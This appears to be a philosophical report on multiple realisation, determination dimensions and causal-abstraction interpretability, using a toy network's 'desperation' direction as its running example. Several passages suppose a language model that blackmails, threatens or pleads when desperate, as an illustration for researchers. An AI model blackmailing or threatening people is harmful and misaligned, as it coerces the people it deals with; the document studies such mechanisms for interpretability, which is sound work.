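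One apparent case of vision with a new realiser comes from an experiment on ferrets. Researchers rerouted the nerves from the eyes of developing ferrets so that visual signals reached the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see, but they did significantly worse than normal ferrets on visual tests, so Polger and Shapiro deny that the two groups have the same visual function.

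The vectors (3, 1) and (1, 2.5) from the two-unit layer meet some of these conditions. Both activations contribute to the projection, so the vectors differ in features that matter to desperation. They do not differ in intensity, since both projections are 2.6. But they fail the second condition if the same earlier computation produces both vectors and the same weights read them. They are then more like two settings of one mechanism, and there is no reason for a model of the network to put them in different kinds.

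### Two kinds, or two varieties of one kind?

Funkhouser agrees with Shapiro that corkscrews with different mechanisms are different kinds of corkscrew, but he still thinks they all belong to one general kind. In his view, a difference in mechanism is a difference in how something is a corkscrew, so waiter's and winged corkscrews are determinates of one determinable. He does not count them as realisers of the general kind, because two states can realise pain differently without differing as pains.

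The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sees no reason to treat pain differently from corkscrews, and imagines electric versions of both corkscrews. The user presses a button on either one and the cork comes out, so the mechanism is as hidden as the neural mechanism behind a pain. Funkhouser could say that mechanisms are part of what we mean by "corkscrew" but not of what we mean by "pain". He would then need a separate argument for each kind of state, and the answer for desperation in a language model would depend on how researchers had defined desperation.

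Funkhouser's answer does show that finding two mechanisms doesn't by itself justify giving up the general state. We could study one state with two varieties, as zoologists study bears in general and also study brown bears and polar bears separately. Whether to keep the general state depends on whether anything worth knowing is true of all its varieties.

### What neuroscientists mean by degeneracy

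Figdor argues that neuroscientists have their own version of multiple realisation, called degeneracy. This is a reply to the impression, given by the arguments about corkscrews, that only philosophers need the idea. In biology, degeneracy means that structurally different elements can perform the same function or yield the same output. For example, different DNA sequences can encode the same protein.

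Some of the best evidence comes from Cathy Price and Karl Friston, who compared brain scans of healthy people and patients with brain damage while both groups did tasks that involve meaning, such as naming pictures. The patients had damage in the areas active in the healthy people, yet they performed at normal levels, and their scans showed activity in entirely different areas. Price and Friston concluded that none of the areas active in the healthy people was necessary for the tasks.

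With Uta Noppeney, they later proposed a procedure for finding such alternatives. Researchers first scan healthy people to find the areas they seem to use for a task, then check whether damage to those areas impairs performance. If it does not, they scan people with this damage who can still do the task, which may reveal a system that is normally inactive. Interpretability researchers can do something similar more directly by switching off one part of a network and looking for any other part that takes over.

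These findings still leave room for splitting, because people may get the same score on a task by doing different things. In reading aloud, for example, one route recognises the whole word and its meaning, and another converts letters into sounds. Some patients have trouble with irregular words such as "chef" but can read invented words such as "mave", while others have the opposite problem. The two routes therefore differ in what they enable people to read, which is a good reason to treat them as two abilities. Figdor accepts that reading may not be a case of multiple realisation if we distinguish functions by their routes. A cautious policy, in Figdor's view, would count only cases in which different structures carry out the *same* strategy. The picture-naming patients may be such a case, but to be sure we would need to know how they did the task as well as how they scored.

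### Colour vision with different pigments

Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett think that critics have overlooked how properties of parts combine to realise a property of the whole. Aizawa and Gillett's *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences* describes a channel that lets potassium quickly into or out of a nerve cell while blocking other ions. The channel consists of several protein molecules that together form a gate and shift when the nearby electrical charge changes. No single molecule has the channel's property. When many parts contribute to a property in this way, two realisers can differ in many places.

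Their best-known example is human colour vision. Each cone in the eye contains a pigment made of a protein called an opsin and a small light-absorbing molecule called retinal. Light changes the shape of the retinal, which changes the shape of the opsin and starts a chain of reactions that alters the cell's electrical signal. The opsin's amino acids affect which wavelengths the pigment absorbs best. At position 180 in the long-wavelength opsin, some people have serine and others have alanine, and this difference shifts the pigment's peak sensitivity by a few nanometres. Both groups have normal three-cone colour vision, so different molecules seem to realise the same ability.

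According to Aizawa and Gillett, scientists who discover a second mechanism for a higher-level kind can either keep the kind and accept that it has several realisers, or replace it with a separate kind for each realiser. Memory researchers seem to have split memory in this way when they distinguished several memory systems, though Aizawa and Gillett think the real history is more complicated. Vision scientists still speak of normal colour vision despite the differences in opsins. Whether scientists split a kind depends on the kind and on what their theories need, so the discovery of a second mechanism does not by itself require a split.

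Polger and Shapiro answer that the opsins fail their fourth condition, because the differences between them are just individual differences among people with three-cone vision. There is good evidence for this, since people with serine at position 180 tend to need less red than those with alanine when they mix red and green light to match a yellow. The two groups therefore have slightly different abilities. If we describe those abilities roughly enough to count them as the same, then at that level of detail their pigments also work in the same way.

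Aizawa has a stronger reply based on what he calls compensatory differences, where a change in one contributing property cancels a change in another. For instance, a wire's electrical resistance is proportional to its length divided by its cross-sectional area, so doubling both leaves the resistance unchanged. The same kind of cancellation occurs in the two-unit layer. The vector (3, 1) gets 1.8 of its projection from the first unit and 0.8 from the second, while (1, 2.5) gets 0.6 and 2.0, so both projections are 2.6.

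This answers Shapiro's dilemma, since the realisers differ in properties that matter and the result is exactly the same. It is less effective against the stricter test, because Polger and Shapiro can say that a long, thick wire and a short, thin one are the same kind of resistor. Aizawa (2022), in *Polger and Shapiro on realization and multiple realization*, rejects the test's account of realisation as membership of kinds, and argues that it does not affect theories on which one property instance realises another.

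### Splitting a label in a network

Suppose researchers find that either of two mechanisms can lead a model to blackmail someone. In one, activity along the "desperate" direction rises as the model runs out of other options. In the other, the model recognises a situation from fiction and continues the familiar plot. On the view that states should be split, these mechanisms involve two different states, so "the state behind the blackmail" does not pick out a single state. The researchers should name the two states separately before asking what fixes each.

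The order matters because researchers often find a direction by averaging. Suppose the first mechanism produces vectors near (4, 0) and the second near (0, 4). If the two are equally common, the average is (2, 2), which is far from the vectors that either mechanism produces. A probe built from this average might still predict blackmail fairly well, so the researchers might wrongly conclude that they had found one state.

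The researchers could decide whether to split the state by suppressing each mechanism in turn and comparing the mechanisms' other causes and effects. For example, giving the model more time might reduce blackmail of the first kind but not the second. Such a difference would justify two labels even on Funkhouser's view. If they found no such difference, Kim's argument would still be a reason to test each new finding on both mechanisms, but a weak reason to abandon the common label.

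Splitting "desperation" would not make psychological explanations of the model illegitimate. Polger and Shapiro argue in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* that a science is legitimate because it identifies causes that make a difference to their effects, and that it can do so without multiple realisation. If raising the first state makes blackmail more likely, researchers can cite that state as a cause even if it is identical to a pattern of activation.

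Splitting can also go too far. If every difference between activation vectors justified a new label, each label would apply to one vector on one occasion and couldn't be used to predict anything about the next. Kim's comparison of jade with emeralds suggests where to stop. If findings about one mechanism keep holding for another, the two need only one label, like African and non-African emeralds.

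## What a dimension must do to be admissible

Funkhouser and Wilson both leave it to science to discover what a state's dimensions are. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks that a science of pain could count mechanisms among these dimensions, and asks what such a scientific decision would be based on.

Doctors classify some pains by mechanism, distinguishing pain caused by tissue damage from pain caused by nerve damage. This distinction is useful because common painkillers often do little for nerve pain. If two mechanisms produced pains with all the same causes and effects, doctors would have much less reason to distinguish them. To settle such cases, we need a rule for when a variable is an *admissible* dimension of a state, meaning one we can justifiably count among its determination dimensions.

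### A network with two units

We can compare the possible rules on a toy network simpler than the two-unit layer in the earlier examples. The strength of its desperation is the sum of its two activations, h1 + h2. A later component responds to this total, making the model more likely to do something drastic as the total rises. The vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) both have a total of 4, so they make drastic action equally likely.

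The vectors differ in h1 − h2, which is 2 for (3, 1) and −2 for (1, 3). We can describe the layer with either the two activations or their total and difference, because we can recover the activations as h1 = (total + difference)/2 and h2 = (total − difference)/2.

In the simplest version of the network, no later component responds to the difference. In other versions, a second component does. It might make the model write in English when the difference is positive and in French when it is negative. Or it might determine the form of the drastic action, so that the model makes threats when the difference is positive and pleads when it is negative.

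The network also runs on a chip with a serial number. Suppose all chips of this type compute exactly the same numbers, so moving the network from chip 7731 to chip 7732 has no effect on its output. An acceptable rule has to admit the total as a dimension of desperation and exclude the serial number. It is harder to decide whether the rule should admit the difference.

### Differences in the state itself

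Funkhouser's own test is whether two instances of a state differ with regard to that state. It gives the right answers for the total and the serial number, but only because we already know those answers. It cannot settle whether the unread difference counts, because Funkhouser disagrees with Yablo's defenders about what counts as a difference in desperation.

Much of the microphysical detail of an apple's surface makes no difference to the colour anyone sees, and Coleman says in *Determining the Mental-to-Physical Relationship* that it is not what people mean when they talk about physical colours. Scientific colour theory is geared to the reactions of our visual systems, which are not sensitive enough for such detail to help specify a perceptible colour.

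If we generalise the remark, a lower-level variable can specify a state only if it affects the system whose reactions define the state. In the toy network, the later components correspond to the visual system. They do not react to the serial number, so it would not be a dimension of desperation. Nor would the difference be one when none of them reads it.

This version of the rule covers only effects, but functional states also have characteristic causes. Suppose h1 rises when the model is running out of time, and h2 rises when its attempts keep failing. Then (3, 1) is desperation caused mostly by lack of time, and (1, 3) is desperation caused mostly by failure, even if no later component responds to the difference between them. We also classify some injuries by cause. A sunburn and a scald would keep their different names even if the skin were in the same condition.

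*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of relation between features, neural responses and the downstream effects of those responses, and notes that few studies provide evidence for all four. The unread difference is related to features of the model's situation, so a probe could use it to detect why the model is desperate, but the difference has no downstream effects in the model itself.

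The difference need not be a dimension of desperation. If researchers want to classify desperation by its source, the dimension is the source, and the difference is only a record of it. Another network could become desperate from lack of time or from failure without recording which, and the same classification would still apply to it.

### Figuring in the laws

A more demanding rule is that a variable must be nomically relevant, meaning that it figures in the laws about the state and that changing it changes what those laws predict. Physical laws work this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports David Armstrong's observation that Newton's law of gravitation relates determinables, such as force and mass, and that filling in exact values gives a more determinate law. The law specifies how force changes with mass, which is a good reason to treat different values of mass as different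 ways of having a mass.

Few generalisations about minds or networks are as strict as Newton's law. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, proposes that a generalisation can explain if it is *invariant*, meaning that it would still hold under a relevant class of changes. Invariance comes in degrees and allows exceptions. By this weaker standard, "Drastic action becomes more likely as the total rises" counts as a law about desperation in the toy network if it still holds for many new prompts.

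The rule admits too many variables if we apply it to one at a time. Raising h1 from 3 to 4 while h2 stays at 1 makes drastic action more likely, so h1 passes, and h2 passes for the same reason. But if h1 and h2 are both dimensions, (3, 1) and (1, 3) are different points in the space for desperation, even though the laws about desperation do not distinguish them. We have to apply the rule to a whole set of dimensions and require that the laws distinguish any two points in the resulting space. The pair of activations fails this test, but their total passes on its own.

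Gresham's law in economics has a similar structure. If two coins have the same face value, people tend to spend the one whose metal is worth less and keep the other. A coin's weight and the kind of metal matter only because they determine what the metal is worth. A heavy silver coin and a light gold one are equivalent under the law if their metal is worth the same.

In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) uses Gresham's law to argue that physics and economics classify events differently. People can pay with strings of wampum, dollar bills or cheques. Fodor holds that the law's truth and how well confirmed it is do not depend on whether these payments have anything physical in common.

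Paying by cheque is surely a specific way of paying, whatever Gresham's law is about. This is consistent with the rule about laws, because cheques can bounce and banknotes cannot, which gives economists their own reason to distinguish them. Two banknotes of the same value with different serial numbers are a better test. The physical difference between them has no economic effects, and nobody thinks paying with one is a different form of payment from paying with the other.

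Wilson's view in *Determination, realization and mental causation* suggests a more generous rule, that the variable must appear in the laws of *some* science that studies the state. Haug (2011), in *Natural Properties and the Special Sciences*, also holds that which properties are natural depends on the discipline, without assuming that reality comes in levels. The generous rule still excludes serial numbers. Many events have the property in Fodor's example, being transported to a place less than three miles from the Eiffel Tower, but no science has a law that applies to them because they have it. The same is true of the property of happening on chip 7731.

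The voltage in the chip is harder to exclude because it figures in the laws of electronics. It counts only if electronics studies desperation. If studying whatever realises a state is enough to study the state, then electronics studies desperation, and voltage is one of desperation's dimensions. If the science must have laws about the state itself, the generous rule admits hardly more than the strict one. Neuroscience seems to fall in between, because neuroscientists set out to explain pain and call it by that name. Interpretability researchers do the same for desperation, so they could admit the unread difference on the basis of a generalisation such as "the difference rises when time is short".

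Fodor admits a difficulty that affects both rules. He would like to say that the natural kinds of a science are those that appear in its laws, but whether a generalisation is a law depends on whether it is about natural kinds. "There is no firm footing here," he writes. So two researchers who disagree about whether h1 − h2 is a proper variable will probably also disagree about whether generalisations that use it are laws.

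### Separate properties and added powers

Wilson requires that a determinate not be its determinable plus a separate property. This excludes a chip's serial number as a dimension, because the chip has that number even when no network is running on it.

What the requirement implies about the difference depends on whether the network's units can output negative numbers. In many real networks they cannot. The size of the difference can then never exceed the total, so a total of 4 allows differences from −4 to 4, and a total of 0 allows only 0. Similarly, the range of possible saturations shrinks as colours approach black. A layer in such a network could not have a difference of 2 without some desperation, so the difference looks more like saturation than like roundness. But if the units can output negative numbers, the vector (1, −1) has a difference of 2 and a total of 0. The layer then has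 the difference without any desperation, so the difference looks like a separate property.

It is strange for the answer to depend on which other vectors a network could have produced. Suppose two networks both have the vector (3, 1) and treat it in the same way, but only one could have produced (1, −1). It is hard to believe that (3, 1) is a specific form of desperation in one network and desperation plus something else in the other. The requirement excludes clear cases such as the serial number, but it is too crude to settle the case of the unread difference.

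The remaining rule is that an admissible variable must make a difference to powers. If this means the realiser's powers, every variable passes, even the chip's serial number, which gives the chip the power to make a scanner display "7731". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the powers account could say more about why a determinate's additional powers count as "in respect of" the determinable. They could require the variable to change what the *state* enables the model to do. Since a functional state consists in its causes and effects, this is close to requiring that the variable appear in the laws about the state.

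### A dilemma about lower-level dimensions

The following argument is a reconstruction that draws on the dispute between Wilson and Yablo's critics, but none of them gives it in this form.

1. To be a dimension of a state, a lower-level variable either has to figure in the laws about that state or it does not.
2. Suppose it does. Then two realisers that are alike for those laws cannot differ along any dimension of the state, so they are not two specific forms of it.
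3. Suppose it does not. Then, unless some other condition excludes it, the serial number of a chip is a dimension of desperation.

On the first option, multiple realisation is no longer a kind of specification. Funkhouser already believes this, but Yablo cannot accept it. Yablo could reply that no two realisers ever play exactly the same role in the laws, but (3, 1) and (1, 3) do when nothing responds to the difference between them.

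The serial number is a serious problem for the second option because it has several formal features of a dimension. Being desperate to degree 4 on chip 7731 guarantees being desperate to degree 4, but not the reverse. A run entirely on chip 7731 is not on chip 7732, and serial numbers can be put in order. In *Dimensions*, Guo (2017) understands dimensions as respects in which things can be compared, and we can compare two runs by serial number. Guo recognises the further question of which properties are natural, but sets it aside. An account of how dimensions are structured therefore does not tell us which ones to admit.

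Wilson can exclude the serial number because it figures in no science's laws. But she still needs to explain why the voltage is not a dimension of desperation, which is difficult because determination is transitive. If scarlet is a form of red and red is a form of colour, then scarlet is a form of colour. Likewise, if a pattern of voltages is a specific form of an activation pattern, and that activation pattern is a specific form of desperation, then the pattern of voltages is a specific form of desperation. Someone who accepts that the activation pattern is a form of desperation because it realises desperation has little reason to deny that the voltages are a form of the activation pattern, since they realise it.

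Yablo might accept the conclusion. On his view, the complete physical state of the chip, together with the way the chip works, could be a specific way of being desperate. This is consistent, but it makes the idea of a form of desperation much less useful to researchers, because nearly every run of the model would be a separate form.

For functional states, the first option is better, because the laws about desperation describe the causes and effects that define it. Pain is less clear, because how it feels might give it a dimension that appears in no law. But that would not help Yablo much, because a dimension of feeling is not a neural dimension.

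### Variables that explain exceptions

We could also take a position between the two options and admit a lower-level variable if it explains exceptions to the laws about the state, even if it does not appear in those laws. Laws about minds have exceptions, and Fodor thinks that lower-level sciences can explain them.

Fodor describes how psychological laws can have exceptions even if physical laws have none. Suppose a psychological law connects one kind of state to another, and each kind has many physical realisers. For most realisers of the first kind, a physical law guarantees that some realiser of the second kind will follow. If no physical law guarantees this for one of the realisers, the psychological law fails whenever the first state has that realiser, but no physical law has failed.

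Suppose that in the toy network, the law is that a model acts drastically whenever its total is 4 or more, but the second component blocks drastic action whenever the difference is 4 or more. The vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) follow the law, but (4, 0) is an exception, since its total is 4 and the model does nothing drastic because the difference is also 4. The middle course would therefore admit the difference in this network. It would exclude the serial number and, in the simplest version of the network, the difference as well, since no component reads it there.

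Many things can explain an exception without being a dimension of the state. A power cut explains why a desperate model did nothing, and a seizure explains why someone in pain did not pull away from a flame. Fodor's own exceptions are often of this kind. He mentions lapses in behaviour that physiologists can explain but that are irrelevant to psychological theory.

When an exception is regular enough to be interesting, we can usually amend the law. In the example, we could say that a model acts drastically if its total is at least 4 and its difference is less than 4. The difference then appears in the law about desperation, so we need no special rule to admit it. Fodor warns against amending laws too freely. If economists recognised a separate kind of monetary system for every physical way of realising one, they would avoid exceptions only by having no generalisations left to state. He tolerates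 exceptions in order to keep the higher-level kinds as they are, so he is not offering a way to add dimensions to them.

The middle course also does not help Yablo answer his critics, whose objection concerned realisers that do not differ at all with respect to the mental state. Such realisers do not produce different exceptions, so a rule about exceptions cannot make them two forms of the state.

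Exceptions to a law are still a good guide to where an unknown dimension might be. If adding a "desperate" direction to a model's activations usually leads to blackmail but sometimes doesn't, researchers should compare the two groups of cases. A variable that separates the groups may belong in a better statement of the law.

### The rules compared

The table applies each rule to the toy network. In the column where a second component takes the difference as input, that component selects between threats and pleading.

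| Rule for admitting a variable | h1 + h2 | h1 − h2, unread | h1 − h2, read | Chip used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It marks a difference in the state itself | Yes | Disputed | Yes, if the form of the action is part of the role | No |
| The laws about the state distinguish its values | Yes | No | Yes, if the form of the action is part of the role | No |
| It figures in the laws of some science that studies the state | Yes | Perhaps, if interpretability has laws about it | Yes | Serial number no, voltage perhaps |
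| Its values are not separate properties | Yes | Only if activations cannot be negative | Only if activations cannot be negative | No |
| It changes the powers of the realiser | Yes | Yes, since instruments can measure it | Yes | Yes |
| It changes the powers of the state | Yes | No | Yes, if the form of the action is part of the role | No |
| It explains exceptions to the laws | Not needed, as it is already in the law | No | Only if it sometimes prevents drastic action | Only if some chips are faulty |

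The condition about the role is needed because the second component can read a difference and use it in a way that has nothing to do with desperation, such as to choose between English and French output. Threats and pleading are more plausibly two ways of acting desperately, but someone who defines desperation as a tendency to take drastic action of any kind can still regard the choice between them as a separate matter.

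Researchers can have good reason to include the form of the action in the role. Suppose they find that an offer of help ends the pleading kind of desperation but not the threatening kind. The difference then helps predict how long the desperation will last, as well as what the model will write. The more such generalisations there are, the stronger the case for treating h1 − h2 as a dimension of desperation.

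### The variables problem

The rule about laws gives clear answers for the toy network partly because the network came with a short list of sensible variables. In real research, somebody has to choose the variables, and L. R. Franklin-Hall argues that a leading theory of explanation has no good way to choose them.

According to Woodward's interventionism, X causes Y if, in some background circumstances, an ideal manipulation of X would change Y. For example, tickling causes laughter if we could change whether someone laughs by changing whether we tickle them. Steering a network is an intervention in roughly this sense. The theory requires only that X have at least two possible values.

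Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, returns to the pigeon that pecks only at red things. Woodward says that redness explains the pecking better than scarletness does, because it is more proportional to the effect. In his version, proportionality requires each value of the cause to go with a different value of the effect. But we can describe the cause as "scarlet rather than cyan", a variable with two values. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so this variable meets the requirement as well as "red rather than not red" does, and the requirement gives us no reason to prefer redness.

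We could add that the values of the cause must cover all the ways in which the effect might come about or fail to. "Red or not red" covers more than "scarlet or cyan", so it is now the better variable. But suppose the pigeon would also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum. By this standard, "red, or food, or tickling, or stimulation", as opposed to none of these, would be better still. Scientists do not explain things with lists of alternatives like this. An ecologist explaining why there are few rabbits will say that foxes have multiplied, not that there were either more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or an outbreak of rabbit influenza.

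Franklin-Hall then considers stability, the extent to which a causal relationship survives changes in background conditions. The link between red and pecking needs only light and a working visual system, whereas the link between the long list and pecking needs the right conditions for every item on the list, so it is less stable. This seems to favour red again, but we can write the conditions into the variable, as in "red in good light, or food in air that carries its smell", and so on for every circumstance in which the pigeon would peck. No scientist would use this variable, yet it meets all three standards, since it matches the effect perfectly, covers every possibility and depends on no background conditions.

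A similar trick brings the serial number back into the toy network. Consider a variable with two values, "(3, 1) on chip 7731" and "(1, 1) on chip 7732". Switching from the first value to the second lowers the total from 4 to 2 and makes drastic action less likely, so the variable is a cause under interventionism. We can show that the chip is irrelevant by changing the chip and the activations separately, but this replaces one bad variable with two good ones, which the theory does not require. The rule about laws excludes the serial number only after we have described the network in reasonable terms.

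Franklin-Hall discusses several ways to restrict the choice of variables. We could use whatever variables scientists use, but this doesn't explain what makes those variables good. It would be even less help in interpretability, where researchers are still looking for the right variables. We could also require variables to track natural properties in David Lewis's sense, which would exclude the long lists. Franklin-Hall is wary of this because philosophers would probably decide which properties are natural by looking at what scientists use. The requirement would also fit badly with Woodward's wish to avoid metaphysical commitments.

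John Campbell prefers variables that we can manipulate. It is much easier to change what people do by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons, so his proposal would favour psychological explanations of behaviour. Franklin-Hall objects that the best explanation would then depend on the tools we happen to have, and that astrophysicists explain many things that nobody can manipulate. In a neural network, the proposal also excludes too little. Researchers can set any activation to any value, so h1, h2, the total and the difference are equally easy to control.

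Woodward's later idea of conditional irrelevance, which came up in connection with fluids, doesn't solve the problem by itself. We can use it to decide what to leave out given a certain variable, but not to decide whether that variable was a good one. Once we know that the light is red, its being scarlet makes no further difference to the pecking. But the light's being red also makes no further difference once we know that the pigeon is in one of the circumstances on the complete list.

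Physics suggests a more practical standard. In *Levels of Explanation*, Robertson and Wilson (2024; Alastair Wilson, not Jessica Wilson) report Eleanor Knox's argument that the levels worth having in physics go with *useful* changes of variable. They warn that any arbitrary choice of details to include or leave out produces a "descriptive level". Dropping a few decimal places from a measurement, for example, would give us a new level in this sense without teaching us anything.

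One test of a variable's usefulness is whether it helps us predict cases we have not seen. The complete list could never predict the pecking, because we would have to know whether the pigeon would peck in a new circumstance before we could tell whether that circumstance belongs on the list. The variable that combines activations with chips also fails, because it has no value outside the two situations it covers. But we can calculate h1 + h2 for a vector such as (2.5, 1.5) before we see what the model does, and we have reason to expect the same behaviour as for (3, 1). The test is less decisive against shorter lists, such as "red or food", though such a list still gives us no reason to expect the pigeon to respond in any particular way to a whistle.

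This partly answers Franklin-Hall, and it makes the choice of variables depend on what helps investigators predict. The choice need not be arbitrary, because the network determines which variables succeed. Philosophers who prefer to talk about laws or powers also need an answer because, as Franklin-Hall points out, every theory of causal explanation faces the problem in some form.

### Related work on neural networks

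Searches of arXiv and the wider web found no published work that applies determination dimensions to neural networks, so the application to the toy network, and to activations generally, is this report's own. Some published work comes close but does not address whether activations *specify* a state.

In the debate about how to test theories of consciousness, *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) comes closest to the toy network. It considers networks that have the same input-output behaviour but different hidden vectors, and defines a network's states by how they lead to one another and to outputs. Two hidden vectors with the same relations therefore correspond to the same functional state. On a functionalist theory, predictions about consciousness should depend on that state and not on how a network encodes it, so the number of units in the hidden layer, for example, should make no difference.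 This agrees with the strict rule about laws, since it treats the vectors as different encodings of one state. Yablo could accept the rest of the argument but hold that the encodings are also different forms of the state.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* describes the levels of a system as a series of many-to-one maps, each of which discards detail. In the toy network, adding the activations is such a map, and it sends both (3, 1) and (1, 3) to 4. Multiple realisability is therefore expected, because any coarser description applies to many finer ones. But it does not settle which of the discarded details are dimensions. Adding the activations discards the difference between them whether or not a second component reads that difference, but there is reason to restore it only if one does.

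The same paper cautions that a state can have different implementations without being realisable in every material. So evidence that several activation patterns can realise desperation in one model is not evidence that desperation could occur in every kind of system.

Interpretability researchers face the choice of variables as a practical problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists among the field's open problems how to divide a network into parts that people can understand, and asks whether we should look for a single correct way to do so. We can divide the toy network in at least two ways, either into its two units, which the engineers built, or into the total and the difference, which its later components may use. If only the total affects what the model does, the second division is better for explaining its desperation, although no single unit in the layer carries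 the total.

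## Whether activations settle which function a network computes

The later components of the toy network respond to h1 + h2, and we can describe the layer as either adding or multiplying two numbers. Addition is the more obvious reading, but the layer multiplies if each activation is the base-2 logarithm of some quantity. Activations of 3 and 1 then stand for 8 and 2, and their total of 4 stands for 16, which is 8 × 2. This is the reverse of multiple realisation, because one network fits more than one functional description. If nothing decides between the descriptions, we cannot say which functional state an activation pattern realises, let alone whether the pattern is a specific form of that state.

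### One gate, two functions

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, argue that there may be no fact of the matter about which of several functions a physical system computes. Their simplest example is an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. Each is at either a low voltage (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or a high one (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high.

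| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means true | If high means false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| Low | High | Low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| High | Low | Low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| High | High | High | true, true → true | false, false → false |

If high means true, the output is true only when both inputs are, so the gate computes AND. If high means false, the output is true when at least one input is, so the gate computes OR. Both labellings fit every voltage anyone could measure in the gate.

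Fresco and colleagues call a system *multiply specifiable* if we can label its physical inputs and outputs in two ways that yield different functions. They think the possible functions are still limited, because it is an empirical matter which physical quantities are the system's inputs and outputs. For example, no labelling of the two voltages makes this gate compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

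Some functions escape the problem. A NOT gate turns high into low and low into high, so it computes NOT whichever level we label "true". Such functions are rare. Of the 2^(2^n) logic functions with n inputs, only 2^(2^(n−1)) stay the same when we swap true and false. That is 4 out of 16 for two inputs and 1 in 65,536 for five. These proportions count every possible function equally, and evolution and training do not pick functions at random, but they show that adding inputs does not remove the problem.

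A second example, which Fresco and colleagues adapt from Oron Shagrir, depends on how voltages are grouped rather than on swapping labels. A device has low, middle and high voltages. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. If we group the middle voltages with the high ones and call both "true", the device computes OR. If we group them with the low ones, it computes AND. This matters for neural networks because their activations vary continuously, so somebody has to decide where to put the boundary between "on" and "off".

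### What the surroundings can settle

Joe Dewhurst has proposed removing the indeterminacy by tying the function to particular physical quantities. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions, so we would lose multiple realisation. Other philosophers appeal to what the states represent, but that requires a theory of representation, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

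Fresco and colleagues look instead at what surrounds the system. Their example is a neuron that helps locusts escape from approaching objects by combining information about an object's angular size and angular speed. Fabrizio Gabbiani and colleagues tested whether the neuron adds or multiplies the two, and addition did not fit the firing rates they recorded. They also found that it multiplies by adding approximate logarithms and then exponentiating the sum. Its input branches compress the signals roughly logarithmically, the signals merge and add up, and the part of the neuron that starts its output spikes then applies an approximate exponential.

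The experiments give good reason to say that the neuron as a whole multiplies. But Fresco and colleagues hold that the function of the zone where the signals merge is still indeterminate. Its surroundings use the product, and another structure connected to the same zone could use the sum. The surroundings might also be open to relabelling, and then we could establish only a relative claim, that if the surroundings compute one function, the zone computes another.

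They also consider saying only that the gate computes "either AND or OR". This would predict the gate's behaviour, but it is less informative than either description alone, and a scientist who stopped there would never have looked for logarithms in the locust.

The gate's indeterminacy does not carry over to desperation as a whole, because a state counts as desperation by having certain causes and effects. The causes are events such as failed attempts described in a prompt, and the effects are events such as threats in a reply. We cannot relabel these events at will, because prompts and replies are written in a language people already understand. If we swapped the labels "desperate" and "calm", we would have to say that repeated failure makes a model calm and that calmness leads to blackmail, which would misuse both words.

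It is harder to settle which function the intermediate steps compute. Suppose one component of the toy network responds to the total, 4, and another raises 2 to the power of the total and responds to 16. The layer then supplies a sum to the first component and a product to the second. We can keep both descriptions as long as we say which component each applies to. Claims that a realiser is a specific form of a state also depend on context. A high voltage is not by itself a specific way of being true rather than of being false, so a realiser can be a form of a state only if it includes enough of its surroundings to settle which state it realises.

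### How to test an algorithm against a network

Interpretability researchers use causal abstraction to test a description of a network by changing the network's activations. They write the description as an algorithm whose variables depend on one another. They then pair each variable with a part of the network, and the variable's values with ranges of activations in that part. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

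Take a network that computes XOR. One algorithm for XOR first computes OR and NAND ("not both") and then checks that both are true. Suppose we think that a certain unit carries the value of OR. We can test this with an *interchange intervention*:

1. Run the network on the source input (1, 0), for which OR is 1, and record the unit's activation.
2. Run it on the base input (0, 0), for which OR is 0, but replace the unit's activation with the recorded one.
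3. Make the same change in the algorithm. OR is now 1, and NAND is still 1 because the base input is (0, 0), so the algorithm's output changes from 0 to 1.
4. Check whether the network's output has also changed to 1.

The four possible inputs give 16 pairs of base and source. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree. A score of 1 means that the unit behaves as the OR variable should in all 16 cases. This test is much more demanding than checking that the algorithm gives the right outputs.

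### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like this rule out all but one explanation. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely. They trained networks on logic functions and kept them small enough to search exhaustively, so that they could count the explanations.

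They examined two strategies. In the one they call "where-then-what", researchers find a *circuit*, a subset of the units and connections that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret its parts. In "what-then-where", researchers start with a candidate algorithm and search for parts of the network that match its variables.

Their main example is a network trained on XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. For the circuit-first strategy, they ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that each unit could be computing, reading activations above a chosen boundary as 1 and those below it as 0. An interpretation was valid if the gates and the activations always agreed. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. For the algorithm-first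 strategy, they tried only two algorithms and found 159 mappings with a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because Méloux and colleagues left out the largest circuits to keep the search manageable.

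Incomplete training does not seem to be the cause, since training the networks much further only modestly reduced the number of matching algorithms. Training one network to compute several functions did reduce the number of explanations, up to about four functions. This gives some reason to expect fewer rival explanations for a state with many different causes and effects than for a single logic gate, although a language model also has far more parts in which to find them.

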